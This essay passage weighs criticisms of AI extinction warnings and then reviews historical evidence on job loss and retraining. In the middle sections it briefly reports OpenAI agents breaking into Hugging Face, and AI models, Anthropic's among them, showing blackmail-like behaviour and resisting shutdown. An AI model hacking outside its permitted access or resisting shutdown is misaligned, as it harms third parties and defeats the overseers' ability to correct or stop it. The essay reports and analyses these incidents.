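| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; the money could serve both concerns |
| Executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Partly; they are prominent but not alone | Probably not; they already had power and money | It could |
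| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Probably not | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians aim their laws at future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to another. They grant that some measures compete. For example, removing biased material from training data may help against discrimination but do little against an AI takeover. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

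One of them works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, so their reasoning deserves scrutiny. Their answer on investment is too hasty. Richard Seymour writes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. If ChatGPT set off the investment boom, then this fear contributed to the boom by helping to create OpenAI.

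The evidence from laws and policy is mixed on whether the alarm distracts governments from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, which Swoboda and colleagues count as attention to present harms. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, replies that the order placed its strongest obligations on the largest models, and that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks. Both descriptions are accurate. In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes, a present harm, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. None of these cases shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

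### Experiments on whether one worry displaces another

The best direct test of the distraction claim is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines with short texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

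The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause present harms, and in the first experiment they raised those ratings by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

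In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Testing that many at the usual 5 percent level would produce three or four "significant" results by chance even if no effect existed, so they applied a stricter standard, which this result just missed. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but the evidence is against a large one.

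These experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading five headlines. The critics are more concerned with years of news coverage, and with what editors, donors and legislators do. Space at the top of a front page is limited, so one story can displace another there even if readers are able to worry about both. Evidence on this wider question is thin. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, done long before the alarm of 2026, which found that web searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on it were still getting money.

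Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on the public and concluded that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, talk of extinction is too weak to crowd out many other concerns. Coxon's posts showed ten months later that it can get the public's attention, at least briefly. But in a Quinnipiac poll that same month, more Americans said they worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

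### Human misuse and folly

Some critics accept that AI could do terrible damage but think people would be to blame. They say a careless engineer, a greedy company or a terrorist is more likely to cause a disaster than a machine with plans of its own. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty.

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as ignorance, recklessness or malice.

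2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailty.

3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.

4. If people can reduce the risk in this way and should do so anyway, there is little need to spend much on studying takeovers by a superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues accept the third premise. They think the first holds for some risks but perhaps not for all, because researchers who each act sensibly could together produce something dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty, but if every harm from technology counts as frailty, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough for the second premise to hold. They find the fourth the weakest, because learning which human mistakes would matter in the worst scenarios requires studying those scenarios,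 and people can work on both the scenarios and the mistakes.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face give the argument some support. Ball cites Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She says the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

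Mitchell is right that people made the mistakes, and better security would have prevented this break-in. But the damage an engineer's mistake can do also depends on the system. A spreadsheet program left connected to the internet will not break into another company's computers. As agents become more capable, the same carelessness does more damage, so human error and dangerous AI can both help explain the same incident.

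Ball makes a stronger point about responsibility. Journalists widely reported that the model had "gone rogue", and an independent review that OpenAI commissioned described the agents almost as if they were employees, with coordinators and recruiters. Such language can make a company's failure look like the machine's fault. This is a good reason to hold companies liable for what their agents do, and people who fear human extinction from AI can agree with it.

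### Fear as advertising

The sales-pitch theory is that warnings about AI help to sell it, because a frightening product sounds powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of rogue agents get press coverage and impress investors. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls this kind of warning "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

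Seymour's article in Jacobin describes a more plausible mechanism. People who believe a terrible technology is coming anyway may conclude that conscientious people should build it before unscrupulous ones do. That requires a great deal of money, so the risk becomes a reason to invest. Unlike a simple theory of cynical marketing, this explains how someone can sincerely fear AI and still spend a career building it.

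Most of the better critics are making a claim about the effect of the warnings, which can help sales whether or not they are true. Few accuse anyone of lying. Seymour and Ball both think Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sell "intentional or not".

It is uncertain how much the alarm helps companies sell AI. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. Companies' paid advertisements show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. OpenAI also seems to have tried to keep some warnings quiet. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that thought fear was its best advertisement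 would have had little reason to do that.

Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI company can gain from a reputation for danger in a way that a tobacco company cannot. Being deadlier does not make a cigarette a better product, but an AI model that is better at breaking into computers is probably also better at programming, which customers pay for.

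Ball's second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that the extinction story should be challenged for its framing, not its numbers. The magazine's summary calls it a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The history doesn't support that. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and O'Sullivan traces the idea to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, when there was nothing to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, perhaps the most alarmed people in the debate, want governments to ban the product altogether. The industry took over an existing fear and may have profited from it. Ball is right that reporters should ask insiders for their reasons and not just their job titles, but a better framing would not settle whether those reasons are good.

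### Rules that suit large firms

Another version of the charge is that companies spread fear to get regulation that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. Suppose a compulsory safety audit costs $10 million. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for one that takes in $20 million. The larger company might welcome the requirement even if the audit made nobody safer.

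In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, which fits this theory well. The companies' responses to actual bills fit it less well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that Anthropic also publicly opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, a far weaker California law that took effect in 2026. But Anthropic's opposition dates from July 2024, and in August, after the legislature had amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

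If the companies had been using fear to win strict rules that only they could afford, they would have had reason to support SB 1047, but most of them did not. They seem to have behaved more like ordinary businesses, which praise regulation in general but resist specific bills. This weakens the charge of regulatory capture through strict rules, but it supports O'Sullivan's complaint that companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while escaping democratic control.

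### Who gains and who pays

A statement can be true even if the speaker has an ulterior motive. A roofer who says that a roof leaks would earn money from the repair but may still be right. The owner does, however, have a reason to ask someone who doesn't repair roofs.

A warning deserves more weight when the speaker loses money by giving it than when the speaker gains from it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is serious. An executive who gains from seeming important might give a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger is serious and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. Hearing that warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 13 percent. A researcher who loses money by speaking out might give a warning 40 percent of the time if the danger is serious and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. Hearing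 that warning instead should raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 31 percent.

Several people have given up something to warn about AI, as Hinton and Coxon did by leaving their jobs. Mrinank Sharma, a prominent safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter that said "the world is in peril", according to the New Statesman. The clearest case is Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them.

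The sales-pitch theory does not easily explain why people resign over fears about AI. Their testimony is still imperfect evidence, because a famous resignation can bring attention and a new career. They are also the most worried members of a large workforce, and news coverage leaves out the calmer colleagues who stay.

The test also applies to the other side. Clegg worked for a company that was selling AI, Marc Andreessen invests in it, and Jensen Huang sells the chips it runs on. All three gain if the public is relaxed about AI, so their reassurance deserves the same suspicion as Altman's warnings. Gebru, Mitchell and Ball have no such stake, so their objections deserve more weight.

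### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's first public sale of shares, in November 2026, is the hardest case for people who want to take the companies' warnings at face value. Less than ten weeks after Amodei called for slower development, his company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

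Anthropic states in its prospectus for possible investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks runs to about 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic also discloses in its risk section that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown.

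US law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, so the existence of this section of the filing proves little, but its tone is more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a great mission but also wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This counts against the claim that the alarm is a sales pitch, because a company that expected talk of doom to sell shares would have dwelt on it in this filing.

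Warnings of doom do not seem to have attracted investors either. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer of the financial firm Siebert, said he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about an operational or security failure that cost money. Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day, so the warnings did not scare buyers away. But the company's revenue had grown 45 percent in three months, to $16.8 billion, which is enough to explain the demand without the warnings.

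Anthropic's positions on safety have also cost it business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its stance could bring "political backlash". It had already faced such backlash in February 2026, when President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This shows that the company will sometimes give up business for a principle, though the dispute was about misuse and not extinction.

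Other parts of the filing are more damaging to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. It will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also presents the sale of shares as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. This is the reasoning Seymour describes, in which the danger justifies the investment.

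Anthropic's founders also can't easily blame shareholders for the pace. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company is legally required to weigh its investors' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity. Its leaders therefore have unusual freedom to put safety first, and the public can judge them by how they use that freedom.

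The flotation does not show that Anthropic's leaders are bluffing. They act like people who believe both that AI is dangerous and that they are the best people to build it. The second belief is the one to distrust, because it is so convenient for them and few AI companies would say otherwise about themselves. Outside assessments of how dangerous the models are, such as METR's, deserve more weight than the company's own.

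### The comparison with a sect

Believers may be sincere and still be wrong. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine robed strangers at the door who say a spaceship is coming and people must prepare for it. Their arguments may be hard to refute on the spot, but most people would rightly send them away because of how they look and behave. Cegłowski thought the fear of superintelligence deserved similar treatment because it has prophets, an approaching end of the world and a promise of paradise, and because it appeals to clever people who enjoy long chains of reasoning.

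O'Sullivan compares the early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, calling it "brilliant and intricate" but disconnected from how engineers built AI. He adds that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, brought these ideas money and access to governments. But he concedes that the abstract work clarified questions of control and long-term risk that were later useful.

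Cegłowski's rule is sensible for someone who cannot judge an argument and has no time to learn. It saves people from most cranks, but it sometimes leads them to ignore a group that is odd and right. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, gives the reason for caution here: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That principle needs a limit, or anybody could demand attention by inventing a large enough catastrophe. A reasonable limit is to ask for some evidence besides the argument.

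In 2016 there was very little evidence. Since then some of the theologians' predictions have become testable, including the prediction that systems built for other tasks would sometimes resist being switched off. Companies now report such behaviour, though often from tests that researchers designed to provoke it. A prediction about a spaceship, by contrast, has no early stages that an outsider could look for in a laboratory.

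The comparison is most useful as a warning against judging the fear by how many people share it. Many of the people who fear AI most have read the same books, worked for the same few organisations and taken money from the same donors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion separately. Hinton's agreement is stronger evidence in this respect, because he made his name in neural networks, outside that movement, and changed his mind late in his career.

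## The claim that displaced workers were always retrained

Another reply to the warnings is that machines have been taking people's jobs for more than two centuries, yet far more people have jobs today than at the start. Neil deGrasse Tyson made this argument to Fox News in 2023. He said that AI would replace jobs, but that it was a mistake to presume "there will be no other jobs for people to do". More people were working than ever before, he said, even though trades such as making buggy whips had disappeared. He admitted that the urge to say "this time is different" was strong now that AI was starting to do creative work, but he resisted it.

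In the American Museum of Natural History's transcript of the March 2026 debate, Eric Schmidt makes a broader claim. He says that every such prediction about jobs has been false because the American economy is "fairly efficient at recycling jobs", though he grants that people get hurt along the way. Gamble (2025), in *Rise of AI will create more jobs than it destroys*, quotes him as saying that each job lost to AI will probably lead to more than one new job. City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* makes the boldest claim, that the fear of mass unemployment or similar hardship from a new technology "has never once proved correct". Business leaders still use the argument. Fortune (2026) reports that David Solomon, the head of the bank Goldman Sachs, appealed to American history in a newspaper article that year.

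Tyson claimed only that other jobs would exist. In everyday arguments, people often add that the workers who lost their jobs retrained and took the new ones. There is good evidence for Tyson's claim but poor evidence for this addition.

### Why the jobs did not run out

Economists have an explanation for why machines can save labour without reducing employment. Suppose a machine lets one weaver make as much cloth as five did before, and the price of cloth falls. If customers then buy three times as much, the trade needs only three weavers for every five it used to have, but if they buy eight times as much, it needs eight. People who spend less on cloth also have money left for other things, and making those things takes workers too.

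A machine can also create work at the next stage of production. When machines took over cotton spinning in the 1780s, yarn became cheap and plentiful, and people still had to weave it by hand. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of handloom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. The women who had spun yarn in their cottages lost that work, but the weavers had never been better off.

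Finally, new kinds of work appear. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940 to the Census Bureau's index. The index lists job titles that people write on the Bureau's forms, and a title is added when it is distinct and common enough. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. To identify new kinds of work, Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that only reworded an old one.

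This figure is approximate because the Census Bureau does not report how many people hold each title. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and the occupation employs a million people, the method counts 400,000 of them as doing new work. Autor and colleagues checked this against the 1940 census, for which the individual titles survive. Occupations with more new titles had more people in new work, but the number rose less than proportionally, so the 60 percent may be too high. A new title also does not always mean a new activity. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, long after people began recommending wine in restaurants. But even if the true figure were half as large, it would still be tens of millions of jobs.

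The same study's findings about who gets the new work are less reassuring. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. Some inventions, such as a 1976 machine for processing mail, resembled workers' tasks and could take over those tasks. Others, such as a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails, resembled what an occupation produced and could give its workers more to sell. Occupations gained new job titles and grew when inventions improved what they produced. Inventions that replaced tasks brought no new titles, and employment in the affected occupations shrank.

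So a mail-sorting machine does not usually create new work for mail sorters. It may help create work in another occupation, which this comparison would miss, but the sorters may not be the ones who get it. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in mid-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, most of it has been in well-paid professions, while new work for people without a college education has shifted towards low-paid personal and health services. Autor and colleagues also find signs that inventions have reduced demand for labour more since 1980 than before, without also creating more demand than before, though they warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

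### Leaving the farm

The largest shift was out of farming. At the museum, Nate Soares raised it as a point against his own side. He said that something like 95 percent of people used to be farmers, that about 2 percent now suffice, and that the other 93 percent are not unemployed. Tyson interrupted to say that this had taken a century. He was less relaxed than he had been in 2023, and he suggested that AI might be advancing faster than society could respond.

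Farming employed 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900, about 22 percent in 1930, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and about 2 percent in 2000, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005).

A trade can shrink slowly with few of its workers changing occupation. Suppose everyone works for 40 years and a trade has equal numbers of workers of every age. One in 40 of the original workers retires each year, so if no young people join, the trade halves in 20 years without anybody losing a job. The farm share of American employment took about 30 years to halve after 1900, so the retirement of old farmers and their children's choice of other work could explain the whole decline.

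After 1945, farming's share of the workforce fell faster, by three quarters in 25 years. By the same calculation, retirement alone would have cut it from 16 percent to 6, and growth in the rest of the workforce would have lowered it further. But some young people still went into farming, so many farmers and farm workers must have left in mid-career. This calculation does not track real families, but it shows that an economy can move most of its workforce out of an occupation without retraining many people, if it has two generations to do it.

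### British wages during the Industrial Revolution

Even workers who keep a job may wait a long time to benefit from the machines. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English manufacturers growing rich while the mass of workers stayed poor. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) argues that he was largely right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

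Allen attributes the delay to the new technology's need for capital. The inventions made investment more profitable, so a growing share of national income went to profits, and the owners put much of this money into more mills and machines. Wages began to rise with output only when investment had caught up with what the technology required. On this account, the delay was part of how industrialisation worked, and workers' later gains depended on the earlier profits.

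Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages was much smaller. He calculates that Allen's method should give a rise in output per worker of 39 percent instead of 46, and that Allen's own index of living costs gives a rise in real wages of 18 percent instead of 12. Crafts also points out that adjusting wages for the prices of what workers bought measures how well they lived, while adjusting for the prices of everything the country produced measures how much of that output they received. The two measures diverged because British manufactures such as cotton cloth were quickly becoming cheaper. Workers could therefore receive a steady share of national income while their wages bought little more than before.

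Crafts estimates that labour's share of national income rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, while Allen estimates that it fell to 44 percent. If Crafts is right, the machines did not shift income from workers to their employers on the scale Engels thought, and the share going to profits grew at the expense of landowners.

That is a serious objection to Allen, but it gives little support to the claim that workers soon shared in the gains. By Crafts's figures, real wages rose 11.6 percent between 1770 and 1820, or about 0.2 percent a year. He considers this quite a good result because the population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770, and in earlier times such growth would have cut wages by about a quarter. Other historians have more optimistic estimates, the highest of which is a rise of 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, but neither Allen nor Crafts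 finds them more convincing.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes a summary by historians that wages eventually rose to reflect higher productivity, but that by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime. Someone who started work in 1780 would have benefited little from the wages of 1860.

### The handloom weavers

National averages also hide what happened to the workers replaced by machines. The handloom weavers had gained more than almost anyone from the spinning machines, because there was plenty of yarn and too few people knew how to weave it. Allen estimates that from 1793 to 1817 they earned 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to that of building labourers.

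Handloom weavers' high earnings made it worthwhile to replace them. The power loom that William Horrocks patented in 1802 averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. It could compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than handloom weavers. Another new machine prepared the thread in advance, so one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms. Allen estimates that if handloom weavers had never earned so much, a power loom would have had to be about twice as fast to pay for itself. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of cotton cloth woven on power looms rose from 5 percent to 95 percent.

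Acemoglu and Johnson write that a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions, displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers. The real wages of handloom weavers fell by more than half from their 1806 level. The power loom cannot have started that fall, because it wove so little of the cloth before 1815. The number of handloom weavers was still rising until 1820, which probably also held down their pay. But once the power loom was cheap and fast, their pay had no prospect of recovering.

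Hand weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, but their numbers did not fall until the 1830s and 1840s. Many evidently stayed at their looms for years for falling pay because they had few other options. This can happen wherever a machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces. In Ulster, where a man would weave linen for a shilling a day, hand weaving survived in the 1840s even though the power loom needed only minor changes to weave linen. The power loom took over in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made labour scarcer and more expensive. Employment figures can therefore stay high for some time while a trade is being ruined.

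Allen counts weavers but does not follow individuals, so his figures don't show how many found work in the mills, how many moved to other trades and how many became destitute. Britain had no public programme to retrain them, so their history can't show whether one would have helped.

The Luddites attacked textile mills because they feared that machines would end good textile jobs. City AM's article counts them among the people who were wrong, since Britain went on to become an economic superpower. Britain's growth did benefit later generations enormously, but handloom weavers lost their good jobs within about thirty years of the Luddite revolts. A prediction that weavers would be ruined would have been correct, even though work did not run out for everybody.

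### The telephone operators

Historians can trace what happened to individual American telephone operators. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. Its operators, nearly all young women, connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years the company replaced most local operators in more than half of its network with dial telephones and mechanical switches.

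AT&T introduced dial telephones one city at a time, and similar cities switched at different dates for reasons that had little to do with their labour markets. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences to study the effects in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). They followed women from one census to the next, using family-tree records to trace those who had changed their names on marriage. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and both with similar women in other jobs.

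When a city switched, its number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Yet the young women who grew up there afterwards were as likely to have a job as those who came before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who were now easy to hire. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in these cities settled at a much lower level, although the wage data are limited. These findings are the best evidence for Tyson's argument because they show local economies making up for the sudden loss of a major occupation.

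The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than they would have been without the switch. Operators of all ages who were still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. These effects would probably have been larger if fewer women at the time had stopped working after a few years anyway.

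A 1933 government report cited by Feigenbaum and Gross describes 78 operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including 10 in shops, 8 in offices and 4 in factories. The remaining 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed for a time and now earned less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find jobs for the women, which may have helped but was not retraining.

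New work also did not appear everywhere. In cities that depended on manufacturing, and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the gains in other work. The shock was limited too, because operators held about 2 percent of young women's jobs and the rest of the local economy did not have to absorb many people at once.

In another study of AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross examine why the company took nearly a century to automate call switching. Almost everything else in the business depended on the operators, and the company had to reorganise around the new machines. City AM's article makes a similar point about vehicles, which stay on the road for 15 years or more before their owners replace them. Such delays give young people time to choose another career, but they do much less for a 40-year-old woman who has been an operator for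 twenty years when her city switches.

### What losing a job costs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used administrative data from Pennsylvania. It covered people who had been with their employer for at least six years and left in the early or middle 1980s, while the firm was cutting a large part of its workforce. Compared with similar workers who kept their jobs, these workers lost an average of 25 percent of their yearly earnings in the long term. The losses differed little between men and women or between age groups, and they were substantial even for people who found new jobs in similar firms.

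Large losses also appear in national data, not only in Pennsylvania, where heavy industry was collapsing in those years. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records going back to 1974 to add up what men with at least three years in their job lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff. They gave less weight to losses further in the future. The total was 1.4 years of former earnings if the layoff happened when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For a man who had earned $50,000 a year, that is equivalent to losing $70,000 in the first case and $140,000 in the second.

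These studies cover everyone who lost a job when a firm shrank, whether because of machines, imports or bad management. They may exaggerate the usual harm from automation, because firms often introduce machines gradually. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019) studied Dutch firms in years when they spent unusually large sums on automation. Over the following five years, the workers already employed there lost about a tenth of one year's earnings on average, mainly because some were out of work for a time. Older workers lost more. The average includes the many workers who stayed with the firm, so it doesn't show the losses of those who had to leave.

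A long-serving worker's pay often reflects seniority, knowledge of a particular plant, or a union contract, which a new employer has no reason to pay for. This may explain why displaced workers' earnings losses last so long. It also limits how much retraining can help, because a steelworker who replaces an old skill by learning to repair air conditioners still starts at the bottom of another firm's pay scale.

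### What retraining achieves

Retraining programmes are easy to overrate because people usually enrol just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, and most would earn more a year or two later even without a course. A fair test has to compare them with similar people who did not get the training, preferably people excluded at random.

The largest test of this kind in the United States evaluated the adult and displaced-worker programmes under the Workforce Investment Act, the main federal law on job training at the time (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*). A lottery split roughly 35,000 people in 28 areas into three groups. The first could use only basic services such as job listings, the second could also get individual help from staff, and the third could get both and possibly money for a course. After 30 months, the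 people with access to individual help had earned more than those with only the basic services. The offer of money for training brought no detectable further gain.

The result does not prove that training is useless. Many people in the groups without funding found courses by other means, which reduced the difference between the groups. Someone who spends a year in class also gives up a year's pay, and 30 months may be too short to earn it back. But the result is disappointing for anyone who expects public retraining to make up for a lost career, and cheap advice did better than the courses.

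The sample also mixed displaced workers with other adults who were looking for work. Andersson, Holzer and colleagues (2013) studied the two groups separately in *Does Federally-Funded Job Training Work?*, using records from two states. They compared people who received training with people in the same federal programmes who did not. The training moderately raised the employment and earnings of the other adults, but not those of the displaced workers. People were not assigned to training at random, so those who chose it may have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show.

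The gains from retraining depend heavily on what people study. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) combined the earnings and college records of people in Washington State who had lost jobs in the early 1990s. A year's worth of community college courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. The gains from technical, mathematical and scientific courses were 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while other courses brought little or nothing.

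These gains can be compared only roughly with the losses that the same economists found in Pennsylvania, because the places and years differ. If a worker's earnings had fallen from $100 to $75, a 9 percent gain would raise them to about $82, a 14 percent gain to about $86, and a 29 percent gain to about $97. Most courses therefore recover only part of the loss, but a good technical course could recover much more.

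Trade Adjustment Assistance is a better test of retraining for displaced workers because it is designed for them. This American programme offers people who lose their jobs to foreign competition longer unemployment benefits and money for training. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) compared participants with other unemployed people who had similar backgrounds. Participants earned far less at first, because many were in training, and still earned somewhat less in the fourth year.

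Hyman (2018) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Government investigators decide whether a plant's workers qualify for the programme, and some are stricter than others. Cases are assigned to investigators almost at random, so Hyman could compare workers who got a lenient investigator with workers who got a strict one. Using data on about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that those who qualified earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded to nothing by the end.

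Hyman's method is the more convincing of the two, because matching can't rule out that the people who signed up had the worst prospects. His longer follow-up also gave the training time to raise earnings. But in most cases $50,000 would not make up for the losses that Davis and von Wachter found, and the gain disappeared after ten years.

The most successful courses prepare people for a particular industry in which employers are hiring. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised evaluations of such programmes, which train people for fields such as health care or information technology, teach them how to behave at work, and help them with practical problems. The programmes raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent after the training. But they screen applicants carefully, and most participants are low-paid workers, many of them young, who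 had no well-paid career to lose. The results therefore don't show that training would work equally well for a displaced 55-year-old machinist.

Retraining also came too late to explain most of the history people cite. The United States started its first large federal retraining programmes in 1962. By then handloom weaving had been gone for a century, dial telephones had replaced most local operators, and fewer than one in ten American workers was still on a farm. Economies adjusted to these changes mainly because older workers retired and young people learned other trades, often with more schooling than their parents had. Displaced workers took whatever jobs they could find, often worse ones, or stopped working.

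Tyson was therefore right that other jobs appeared, and Schmidt has so far been right about predictions of permanent mass unemployment. But the popular belief that displaced workers were retrained for the new jobs is mostly false. Organised retraining has played a small part, although the better programmes suggest it could have played a larger one.

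## Whether the history of work applies to advanced AI

The switches that replaced telephone operators could not do office work, so young women could become secretaries instead. Power looms and tractors also took over only certain tasks. People kept an advantage in many others, and when new tasks appeared, employers had to hire people to do them. The history of work is reassuring because of this limit on machines, which would disappear if AI became as good as people at nearly everything, including tasks that don't exist yet.

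The financier Steven Rattner has defended the historical argument, saying that higher productivity has always led people to spend more, which creates jobs. The blogger Kevin Drum replied in *Please God, no more about the Luddites* on Jabberwocking that one Industrial Revolution is too few to generalise from. It mostly replaced muscle, so people still had to do the thinking. A machine that could do anything a brain can do would also take the new jobs.

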